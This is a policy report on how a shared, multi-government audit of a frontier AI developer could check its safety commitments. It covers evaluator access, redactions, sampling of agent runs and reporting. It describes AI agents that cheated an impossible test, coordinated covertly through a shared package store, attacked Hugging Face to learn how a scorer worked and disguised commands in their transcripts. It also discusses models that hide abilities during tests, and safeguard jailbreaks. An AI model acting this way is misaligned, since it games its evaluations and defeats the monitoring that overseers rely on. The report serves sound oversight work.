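| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models covertly work against their developers, for agreed models and periods |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Only with staff OpenAI has authorised, though Apollo can suggest others |
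| Company's power over reports | Narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly | Redactions of confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain their effect |

The other assessors have different limits. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is narrower than METR had proposed. Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, but may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages.

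OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It can also fairly say that Apollo will see more about its chosen question than most outside evaluators have. But the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A regulator therefore could not use them as a compliance audit, though they may be good research.

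### The fight over publication

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Yet two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. One of those people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

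Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before had controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but did not want approval rights over the full text of reports. It also said evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

Both kinds of terms have precedents. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the company's communications and legal team had to approve the published account (METR, 2026). Earlier in the year, METR assessed the risks from AI agents at four companies. Those companies could decide what non-public evidence appeared in the public report but had no editorial control (METR, 2026). The second arrangement is much better, because a company that can approve a whole report can delay or block its conclusions.

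Even then, evaluators may hold back so that developers will invite them again. METR and Redwood stood by their report on the Hugging Face attack and said OpenAI's redactions and edits had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. A compulsory audit largely removes that pressure, since Larkfield cannot respond to a harsh report by going without an auditor the following year.

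Redactions would still matter, because Illinois receives only the redacted copy. The auditor should compare that copy with the full text and sign a statement on whether anything important is missing. METR has done this for Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6. It read the full text and considered, among other things, how much Anthropic had redacted and whether the stated reasons were sound (METR, 2026).

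### The OpenAI dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it fired him because of how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be fired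 next.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had all broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers described in their open letter, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

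The case is a problem for auditors either way, because an employee who doesn't know what he may tell an auditor will say as little as possible. Apollo's terms could make this worse. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

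Larkfield's contract should list the subjects that any employee may discuss privately with the auditor, and forbid punishment for discussing them. If Larkfield believes someone went beyond the list, an independent lawyer should decide whether they did before Larkfield acts. This would slow Larkfield's response to a genuine leaker, but the auditor would hear from people who otherwise would not speak to it.

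### What changes with several governments

Larkfield's auditor would serve four governments with different laws on secrecy. Nobody has tested a shared AI audit against those laws. The arrangements proposed here are based on general legal principles, and local lawyers would have to check them.

A trade secret usually keeps its legal protection only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Showing one to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement should not end that protection. But if a government takes a copy, a freedom of information law might force it to publish the secret. Larkfield could instead let officials from every member read the most sensitive evidence in a reading room, without copying it. Sending two Australian officials for a week might cost $20,000, and they could not reopen the file if they thought of another question after returning to Canberra.

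Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers. Showing them to an outsider can end that protection, and many American courts hold that a company disclosing them to one government gives up the privilege against everyone. Larkfield would have reason to worry, because a member's attorney general could also sue it. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

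The auditor should ask for the underlying facts, such as the log that engineers kept during an incident, rather than for the developer's legal advice. Larkfield might label ordinary engineering reports as legal advice to withhold them, so an independent lawyer should review a list showing the author, recipients and subject of each withheld document. The review would cost $100,000 for 2,000 documents, at five minutes each and $600 an hour.

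Personal data appears in agent transcripts and in access logs, which name employees. EU law restricts sending such data abroad, and viewing it from abroad can count as sending it. Larkfield could keep European data on European servers, let the auditor run its searches there, and replace names with codes. The codes have to preserve whatever the audit question depends on. For example, to check the two-person rule, the auditor must be able to see whether two different people gave the approvals and whether both people were senior.

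Under American export controls, showing controlled technical information to a foreign national can count as an export to that person's country, even if it happens in California. An Australian on the audit team might therefore need a licence to read a document that her American colleague can open without one. Larkfield should identify controlled material when it signs the contract, and the auditor should apply immediately for licences for named staff. The licences could take months to arrive, and until then the American staff would have to handle the controlled material and pass on only what the rules allow. That wait is more tolerable in a four-year appointment than in an annual one.

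Even a team with the right clearances may produce findings that it cannot share. If a test showed that Larkfield's model could supply a missing step for a biological weapon, the American government might classify the details. National institutes could run such tests themselves, since OpenAI already has voluntary agreements with the American and British institutes (OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025). The auditor would then tell every member, in one unclassified sentence, whether Larkfield's safeguards met the agreed requirement. The other members would have to trust that sentence, so a second institute should repeat the test whenever the governments allow it.

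### One auditor for competing developers

OpenAI and Anthropic fear that evaluators will carry their secrets to rivals. A person familiar with their negotiations told Reuters that the companies had discussed having their employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from simultaneously working at another. Observers would be reasonable in a reading room but not in an interview, where their presence would discourage staff from speaking freely.

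METR already handles confidential information from several competing developers. It divides company data into four classes by sensitivity and uses information barriers to limit who can see it (METR, 2026). Its researchers can view transcripts only from models they have permission to work on, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). METR also disclosed two security incidents this year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

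The simplest protection is a separate team for each developer, but it takes a lot of people. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). Assigning six people to each of the six companies in the White House accord would take up more than 70% of that staff.

Limits on moving between teams further reduce an auditor's capacity. Suppose an auditor has 24 people in four teams, six of them change teams each year, and each must first spend six months away from confidential work. The auditor loses three person-years of audit work each year, an eighth of its capacity. It could recover some of this by having people write tests or train new staff while they wait. A shorter wait would take less time from audits, but what someone learned about one developer's training methods might still be useful to the rival they audit next.

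Separate teams also make it harder to compare developers, which is one of the main reasons for sharing an auditor. Suppose Larkfield and a competitor each have 200 copies of their weights and each missed an approval for one copy. One team might call this a minor lapse and the other a serious breach. To keep the teams consistent, two senior reviewers could read every team's written findings but none of the underlying technical material. All four teams could also grade the same invented case each year. The two reviewers would learn about weaknesses at all four developers, so they would need the strictest security and the longest ban on working for any of them.

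METR's assessment of four companies suggests that comparison is possible. Between February and March 2026, METR examined the risks from AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, wrote a private report for each company, and published one report covering all four (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). But all four had volunteered and the project covered one type of risk, so it does not show that they would accept the same arrangement for a compulsory security audit.

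### When the developer refuses access

Evaluators have already had to leave important questions unanswered. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, after six hours of expert work, found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting around them. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but that the institute could not properly test whether the final version worked. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page records only that Apollo "declined to provide any formal assessment" of Claude Opus 4.6. An auditor has to give more detail than that so that a regulator can tell what remains unchecked.

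Suppose Larkfield gives its auditor ten months of access logs but refuses to provide those for April and May, citing security. The auditor should first record what it asked for, when it asked, who refused and the reason they gave. It should then offer a less intrusive alternative, such as reading those two months on site with employees' names replaced by codes, and give Larkfield ten working days to reply. Without a deadline, Larkfield could negotiate until the report was due.

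If Larkfield still refuses, the report should state that, because of the refusal, the auditor cannot tell whether anyone copied the weights without approval in April or May. It should list the commitment as unverified for the year, because ten clean months are no evidence about the other two. The report should make clear that this is an adverse finding but not proof of a breach. The auditor should follow the same procedure if Larkfield has a good legal reason for refusing, such as an export licence that has not arrived, because the logs still have not been read. The reason may, however, affect how a regulator responds.

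## Turning safety commitments into checks, and carrying them out

Before Larkfield's auditor opens any logs, it needs to know what to check and what counts as a failure. Neither the laws nor Larkfield's own framework defines these precisely enough. Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), but Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for outside assessment of AI companies as nascent. The member regulators will have to write most of the common criteria themselves.

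### Building the common criteria

The members can start by listing every duty in each law and every promise in Larkfield's framework, one per line. Many lines will match because the American state laws closely resemble one another. An Illinois framework must cover catastrophic risk assessment, mitigations, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and risks from internal use, according to the summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* page.

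Beside each line, the members write down the evidence that would settle it. If the same evidence would settle two duties, they merge them into one common criterion, even if the laws use different words. Whatever remains goes into a national annex. For four of Larkfield's commitments, the result might look like this:

| Larkfield's commitment | Common criterion | Evidence | Left for the annexes |
|---|---|---|---|
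| Run every safety test listed in the framework on the final version of a model before release | Larkfield finished every test, on the version it released, before the release | Test records, version codes, the signed release decision | Illinois: the contents of the public report on the model. EU: whether the tests followed standardised protocols |
| Let nobody copy the weights of an unreleased model without approval from two senior employees | Every copy had two valid approvals beforehand | Access logs, approval records, the list of senior employees | Australia: security controls that the two-person rule does not cover |
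| Report serious incidents on time | Larkfield recorded when its staff first suspected an incident, when they confirmed it and when they told each authority | Incident log, staff messages, receipts | Each member's definition, deadline and recipient |
| Keep AI agents working inside the company off the internet unless an engineer approves the connection | No agent made an unapproved connection | A list of all runs, transcripts, network records | Illinois: the three-monthly summaries of risks from internal use |

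The Illinois annex for testing mostly involves checking paperwork. When a large developer releases a model, its public report must include machine-readable summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators took part (McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). Once the auditor has the test records, it can check the report in an afternoon.

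Incident reporting is harder to merge. Illinois gives developers 72 hours from learning of a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to a summary by the software vendor Carahsoft. The FRONTIER Act would also allow 72 hours, but counted from when the developer had enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred.

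Suppose a Larkfield engineer notices strange network traffic at 9 am on Monday, the security team confirms a break-in at 3 pm on Wednesday, and Larkfield reports it at 11 am on Friday. If the clock started on Wednesday, Larkfield took 44 hours and met the 72-hour deadline. If it started on Monday, Larkfield took 98 hours and was 26 hours late. The auditor should put all three times in the common part of the report and let each member apply its own rule. Adopting the strictest deadline for everyone would be simpler, but Larkfield would then receive adverse findings for breaking a rule that some members do not have.

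Some promises are too vague to check. If Larkfield's framework commits it to "robust" security, the auditor should ask Larkfield before the audit to state what that means in practice. If Larkfield doesn't, the auditor should list the promise as unverifiable. The auditor also has to judge each event against the version of the framework in force that day. Otherwise Larkfield could break the two-person rule, delete it in November and pass an audit in December. The audit report should list every change that weakened a commitment during the year.

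In Illinois, the duties to have a framework and an audit both begin on 1 January 2028. An auditor who did the fieldwork that month would have almost no Illinois record to examine, so Larkfield should schedule the first audit's fieldwork for late in 2028.

### Whether the promises are good enough

Compliance means that a developer followed its framework, and adequacy means that the framework is good enough. Larkfield could keep every promise in its framework and still be dangerous, because the promises might be too weak.

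Regulators can share a finding on compliance because whether a developer kept its commitments is mostly a matter of fact. If someone copied the weights with only one approval, that fact is the same in Brussels and Illinois. But whether the commitments are adequate depends on how much risk a government will accept, and for what benefit. The FRONTIER Act makes this explicit in its test, which is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

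Suppose every regulator agreed that Larkfield's model had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that would cost Australia $50 billion. The expected cost to Australia would be $5 million a year. The model's benefits would outweigh that risk if Australians gained $20 million a year from it, but not if Larkfield had few Australian customers and the gain was only $2 million. The regulators would probably also disagree about the 1 in 10,000 estimate, since there is no record of past AI disasters to base it on.

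The FRONTIER Act would give the two questions to different examiners. Under the bill text on Rep. Lori Trahan's website, the annual auditor would judge compliance with the framework. The IVO, which only the largest developers would need, would judge adequacy at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it would fix any weaknesses, and the IVO would have another seven to give an opinion on whether those fixes were enough.

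The work of the IVO and the annual auditor would still overlap. The developer's summary of each IVO assessment must include the IVO's view on whether the developer followed its framework, so both would judge compliance and might disagree. The federal annual audit would also be narrower than the Illinois audit, which covers the Act's other duties as well as the framework. For example, the Illinois audit would clearly cover a late incident report, but the federal audit would cover it only if Larkfield had also promised in its framework to report on time.

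If a shared audit checks only compliance, four governments could receive a reassuring report on a company with low standards. The members can reduce this risk by sharing facts that help them judge whether the standards are adequate, while each reaches its own verdict. Suppose Larkfield's framework requires experts to spend two hours trying to break a model's safeguards. The auditor could report that Larkfield met this requirement, and add that British government testers needed six hours to break GPT-5.5's safeguards. Each regulator could then decide whether two hours is enough.

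### From a claim to an expiry date

The two-person rule shows how an auditor can turn a promise into a finding. Larkfield claims that nobody copied the weights of an unreleased model in 2028 without approval from two senior employees. The auditor first has to define the terms. Automatic backups should count as copies, because a thief could steal them, and "senior" should mean that the person was on a list of senior employees that Larkfield kept at the time.

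The evidence is the access logs, the approval records and that list. Suppose the logs show 200 copies, which is few enough to check them all. The auditor matches each copy to two approvals and confirms that they came from two different people on the list before the copying began. It also watches a Larkfield engineer try to copy a dummy file with only one approval, to see whether the system blocks the attempt.

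Those tests cover only copies that appear in the logs. To look for others, the auditor compares the logs with network records. Weights are very large files, so a transfer of the right size with no matching log entry needs an explanation.

Suppose 199 of the 200 copies pass, but the second approval for the other one came 40 minutes after copying started because an engineer was rushing to replace a failed server. The finding should state that Larkfield broke the commitment once in 200 copies, explain the circumstances, and note that the auditor found no sign that the weights left the company. The members might give the breach a low grade on a scale like the one for medical devices, but saying only that Larkfield "substantially complied" would hide it.

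That finding about 2028 will always be true, but the assumption that the approval system still works can go out of date. Brundage and colleagues recommend that each certification state the conditions it depends on, and lapse or go back for review when one of them changes. Larkfield's might run until 31 December 2029, or end sooner if Larkfield replaces the approval software or moves the weights to a new data centre.

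Other findings should expire sooner. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares how quickly different kinds of assurance go out of date. Tests of a model's behaviour go out of date fastest because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. Access controls and monitoring change more slowly, and governance arrangements, such as who may approve a release, change least. These judgements are based on reasoning, not measurements, but they suggest sensible initial limits of a few months for findings about a model, a year for those about security, and perhaps two years for those about governance.

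### The four assurance levels

A regulator also needs to know how thoroughly the auditor investigated, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level describes how much confidence a conclusion deserves, not how safe the developer is. For example, an auditor could conclude at a high assurance level that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can conclude | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
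|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; test access to one system and some internal documents | It found no glaring problems in that system | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper access to systems, with logs, decision records and interviews | The company did what it claims in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
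| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access and authority to examine anything | The conclusion is very likely true of the whole company | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company is keeping to agreed limits even if it is trying to cheat | Completely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

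The proposal acknowledges that the cost estimates are very uncertain. In January 2026 it described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as "infeasible today". It suggested that AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if large investments began soon.

AAL-2 is the realistic level for Larkfield. At AAL-1, the auditor would largely take Larkfield's word that its logs were complete, which is too weak a basis for a finding that four governments may act on. An AAL-2 audit would catch carelessness and selective reporting in the areas it covered. It would probably not catch a Larkfield executive who was determined to hide a training run, and the report should include that limitation.

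The higher levels also conflict with parts of the shared scheme. At AAL-3, someone other than the developer must pay for the audit, so a scheme in which Larkfield pays its auditor directly could not reach it. AAL-4 calls for several independently chosen teams that do not depend on one another, so no single auditor could reach it. Brundage and colleagues think this level might eventually be necessary to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Each government would then presumably insist on a team it trusted.

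### How many runs the auditor has to read

The auditor can easily check all 200 copies of the weights, but Larkfield's promise about AI agents and the internet is harder to check. If Larkfield's agents completed a million runs in 2028, the auditor could not read them all, so it would read a random sample.

Suppose 1 run in 200 broke the rule. The chance that a randomly chosen run is clean is 199 in 200, or 0.995, and the chance that *n* runs are all clean is 0.995ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation, the auditor needs the chance of an entirely clean sample to be no more than 5%:

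0.995ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.995 ≈ 597.6

The auditor therefore needs to sample 598 runs. The sample size depends heavily on how rare violations are. If 1 run in 100 broke the rule, 299 would be enough, while at 1 in 1,000 the auditor would need 2,995. The total number of runs hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

If all 598 runs are clean, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 run in 200 broke the rule. That still allows for almost 5,000 violations in a million runs. The calculation assumes that the reviewers recognise every violation they read. If they notice only 80%, they need to review 748 runs for the same confidence.

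This works only if the list of runs is complete. Suppose Larkfield gives the auditor a list of 950,000 runs and omits 50,000 from a research team that stores its records separately. If all 5,000 violations were in that team's runs, the auditor could read every run on the list and find no violations, even though the true rate was 1 in 200. Larkfield might not know that the list was incomplete.

The auditor should therefore check the list for missing runs before sampling from it, by comparing it with a record that Larkfield did not use to compile it. This could be the bills for computing time, which every run uses. If Larkfield paid for far more computing than the listed runs and its other known work would need, some runs are probably missing.

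Violations can also cluster in one kind of work. About 700 agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. If 700 of Larkfield's million runs did something similar, a random sample of 598 would have only a 34% chance of including any of them. Sampling each kind of work separately would be better. If all 700 were among 50,000 cybersecurity tests, a sample of 598 of those tests would include about eight of the 700. Separate samples take more time, so the auditor should start with the work in which a violation could do the most harm.

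### What METR found at OpenAI

The investigation of that attack is the most detailed public example of outsiders examining a developer's records after something went wrong. It was not an audit, because the investigators did not check whether OpenAI had kept any safety commitment. But they faced many of the same problems Larkfield's auditor would.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had agreed with the company on seven questions, covering matters such as which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether the agents tried to conceal it. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

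They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had worked out how to leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. OpenAI had given the agents a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a program through a specific weakness. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents given them looked for ways to cheat.

The agents soon worked out how to generate the right answers. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they had not reached legitimately, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, and the agents could have submitted their answers without the attack.

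The evidence changed considerably during the investigation. OpenAI chose the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. The larger set, which METR received on its third visit, came from a search for any agent that had used the main message board. From the first set, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They later learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of one of the main organisers. An auditor who stopped after the first visit would have misunderstood who gave many of the orders.

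METR also tested whether the larger set was complete. It picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this it concluded that agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Many transcripts had gaps, though, so it put the share of board activity it could see at a little over 90%. This test is a good model for Larkfield's auditor, but 100 is a small sample. Even if an auditor traced all 100 messages, up to about 3% of the total could still be missing, according to the sampling formula.

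Some of the records were also false. METR estimates that more than 7% of the transcripts contained commands that agents had disguised as other commands. All the examples it found were small experiments and easy to spot. It found no sign of larger tampering, but a successful attempt might leave none. Like a financial auditor, an AI auditor has to worry about employees falsifying records, but it also has to worry about the AI systems doing so.

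The AI agents that analysed the material for METR ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They once missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and once invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the attackers. METR saw no specific case of the model lying in its analysis, but could not rule it out. Larkfield's auditor should use another company's model for at least part of the work, if the confidentiality terms allow it.

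The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a thorough investigation would require investigators to be able to run the models involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, investigators interviewed staff and saw most of the transcripts, but they could not run the research model that did most of the attacking. Their remit also excluded how training had produced that model's behaviour, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage and OpenAI's planned repairs.

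OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, also attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model. This agreement adds little evidence, because OpenAI drew partly on METR's work. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

The investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, and it shows that a small team can reconstruct a complicated event in a few weeks if the company cooperates. A regulator would next most want to know whether OpenAI's controls were adequate and whether its repairs worked, and the investigation is poor evidence on both.

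### Models that behave differently during tests

Models can recognise tests and behave differently in them, so a good result is less informative than it looks. Suppose regulators think there is a 20% chance that Larkfield's new model could help someone build a weapon. A test detects that ability 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance that it has the ability falls to about 2%.

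Suppose that a model with the ability has a 50% chance of recognising the test and hiding it. The test will then detect the ability only 45% of the time, and the chance that a model has the ability after passing is still about 12%. Failing the test is as informative as before, because a model that helps with a weapon in a test has shown that it can.

An auditor should therefore report that the model gave no useful help in the auditor's tests, rather than that the model cannot help. The auditor should also describe how it looked for hidden abilities. At AAL-2, for example, auditors can examine a model's internal workings for signs that it is deliberately underperforming.

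How much this matters depends on what the developer promised. If Larkfield promised to run certain tests before release, the auditor can confirm that it ran them, no matter how the model behaved during the tests. If it promised that the model would not exceed a certain level of danger, the auditor's finding is only as reliable as the tests.

Records of ordinary work are a useful supplement because a model has less reason to think that anyone is testing it. But they are not enough on their own, because the ExploitGym agents went to great lengths to disguise their transcripts from a scorer that did not exist. Larkfield should store its logs where its agents cannot change them. The auditor should also give weight to controls that work without the model's cooperation, such as network blocks that stop an agent from reaching the internet.

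### Reviews when a new model comes out

Gomez and colleagues cite a figure that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit could be about three models out of date before the next audit. In Illinois, Larkfield would have to publish its report on a new model by the day of release, but the auditor might not check that report for months.

Brundage and colleagues suggest timing checks to match how fast things change. An auditor would examine governance once or twice a year, review releases and incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for settings that can change daily. The FRONTIER Act has a version of this for the largest developers. If an IVO decided that a change to a model had invalidated an earlier favourable finding, it would have seven days to send a supplemental report to the developer and the Under Secretary. The Under Secretary could also order an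 extra assessment after a critical safety incident or a substantial modification.

Larkfield's contract should require a short review of each release, limited to the commitments that the release could affect. The auditor would check that Larkfield had finished the promised tests and run them on the version it was about to release, and that the right people had approved the release. If the whole six-person team spent a week on each of three releases a year, the reviews would take 18 person-weeks. The auditor could not delay a release, but if Larkfield went ahead before the review was complete, the auditor could tell the members that the testing commitment was still unverified.

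The members also have to decide which changes trigger a review. The FRONTIER Act would define a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing its weights, that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Larkfield could avoid a review by splitting one large change into ten small ones. To prevent that, the auditor should compare each new version with the last one it reviewed, rather than with the version immediately before.

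A review should also be required when Larkfield first deploys a powerful model internally. The research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was not intended for release, so a review triggered only by release would never have covered it.

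## Reporting to several countries

Larkfield's auditor has found that one of 200 copies of the weights lacked a valid second approval when the copying began. Under the Illinois Act, the auditor would give that finding to Larkfield, and the state would get a redacted copy up to 30 days later. Regulators in Brussels and Canberra would get whatever Larkfield published. In a shared audit, the auditor needs a way to report directly to every member. Developers will want some assurance that the members won't pass their secrets on.

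### Five kinds of report

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the EU AI Act for failing to distinguish between publishing information and disclosing it in confidence to a regulator. Publication can help a rival copy a system or a criminal exploit it, while disclosure to a regulator with a legal duty of secrecy carries much less risk. A shared scheme has at least four regulators with different secrecy laws, so it needs even finer distinctions.

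| Report | Who reads it | When | May the developer correct facts first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent notice | A duty officer at every member; the developer gets a copy at the same moment | Within 24 hours if the danger continues, or five working days if it is over | No, but the auditor sends corrections afterwards |
| Common report | All members and the developer | Within 45 days of the end of the audit | Yes, within ten working days |
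| National annex | The member whose law requires it, and others if that member agrees | With the common report | Yes, within ten working days |
| Restricted security annex | Named officials, in a reading room | Within a week of the common report | Yes, on the developer's premises |
| Public summary | Anyone | Within 30 days of the common report | Yes, and it may propose redactions |

The 45 days and the five working days come from the medical device scheme, and the 30 days from Illinois. The other times are proposals.

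The developer should be able to correct facts because auditors make mistakes, as METR's investigators did when they mistook an agent's name for a stage in a project. But a developer can also use this chance to soften the report. If the draft says that the second approval never came, and Larkfield shows that it came 40 minutes late, the auditor should correct the draft but refuse any request to call this an "administrative delay". The members should receive a list of every change Larkfield requested and the auditor's decision on each.

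The FRONTIER Act, as posted on Rep. Lori Trahan's website, would skip the correction stage for the largest developers. An IVO would submit its assessment to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. This leaves no time to soften the findings before the regulator sees them, but it also lets simple errors through.

The security annex contains any details that would help a thief. For example, the common report might state that an engineer could get around the approval system, while the annex explains how. The FRONTIER Act allows a similar confidential annex if the public version describes what is missing and why. If the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction went too far, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it and could read the full text privately. Foreign regulators would have no right to this review, so a shared scheme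 would need its own reviewer.

### The right to report without consent

An auditor's right to report could come from a statute, a licence or a contract.

Statute is the strongest source of an auditor's authority to report to a government. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. It could also choose to refer lesser violations to the Attorney General. The bill gives the annual compliance auditor neither power. That auditor would report to the developer, as in Illinois, and the developer would send on a redacted copy.

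In Australia, a bipartisan parliamentary committee proposed in October that experts with access to a developer's systems should have to tell the government about the risks and incidents they find, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. The law assumed for Larkfield includes that duty.

A duty to report is better than mere permission, because the auditor can then tell Larkfield that it has no choice. If reporting were optional, the auditor would have to choose to anger its client, and would be tempted to wait for more evidence.

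A licence condition binds the auditor instead of the developer, because an auditor that fails to report can lose its licence. This suits a shared scheme, since a member may struggle to apply its statute to an auditor in California but can refuse reports from one that broke the conditions. The FRONTIER Act would combine a statutory duty with licensing by requiring IVOs to report and requiring the Under Secretary to revoke the licence of any IVO that failed to do so.

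Contract is the weakest source, but the only one that Larkfield's regulators could use in every jurisdiction today. Larkfield can agree in advance to let the auditor report to all four members. But it might still ask a court to block a damaging report, or sue afterwards for breach of confidence. The FRONTIER Act's immunity for IVOs would not clearly help, because it covers claims over catastrophic harm.

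Anthropic granted METR the right to publish, which lets METR inform the public but does not entitle any regulator to be told.

### When one law requires what another forbids

Suppose the auditor discovers that Larkfield's model can break into a control system that Australian water utilities use. The Australian law gives the auditor 24 hours to report this. But the technical details fall under American export controls, and the auditor has no licence to send them to Canberra, so it may be unable to comply fully with both laws.

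The auditor should split the report and send the Australian regulator a partial notice on the first day. It can probably tell the regulator which model is involved, what kind of system is at risk, how serious the danger is, and which law prevents it from sending the rest. The regulator could then warn the utilities while the auditor applies for a licence, rather than waiting two months for a complete notice.

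An order is harder to deal with if it also forbids the auditor to reveal that the order exists. The auditor could confirm to every member each month that no government had restricted its reports, so that a missing confirmation would prompt questions. This might be unlawful, because a court could treat deliberate silence as disclosure.

Splitting the report achieves little if a law blocks nearly all disclosure. Chinese law, for example, for years kept audit firms from giving their working papers to American regulators.

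### Disclosure gateways and Article 78

A disclosure gateway is a legal provision that allows one authority or auditor to share confidential information with another. The most relevant one for this scheme is Article 78 of the EU AI Act.

The article, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, begins with a duty of confidentiality that binds the Commission, national authorities and "any other natural or legal person involved" in applying the Act. The duty protects trade secrets and source code, among other things. The European Commission's *Recital 167* adds national security, classified information and the integrity of legal proceedings.

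According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*, paragraph 5 allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU. The exchange must be necessary and must follow any relevant international and trade agreements. The foreign regulator must also have a confidentiality arrangement with the Commission or the member state that guarantees "an adequate level of confidentiality".

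If the AI Office wanted to send Illinois its analysis of Larkfield's logs, the Commission and Illinois would first need a confidentiality arrangement. Illinois would have to show that its freedom-of-information law could not require it to release the analysis. The Commission's lawyers would also have to accept that a US state's emergency management agency counts as a regulatory authority of a third country. It probably does, though it is not the kind of authority the drafters mainly had in mind.

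The gateway has two other limits that matter more for an auditor. Sharing is optional (the word used is "may"), so the AI Office could decline. The gateway also covers only the Commission and member states, not the people who work for them. If the AI Office appointed Larkfield's auditor as its independent expert, the secrecy duty would apply to what the auditor learned in that role, and the auditor would have no gateway of its own for sharing it with Illinois or Australia.

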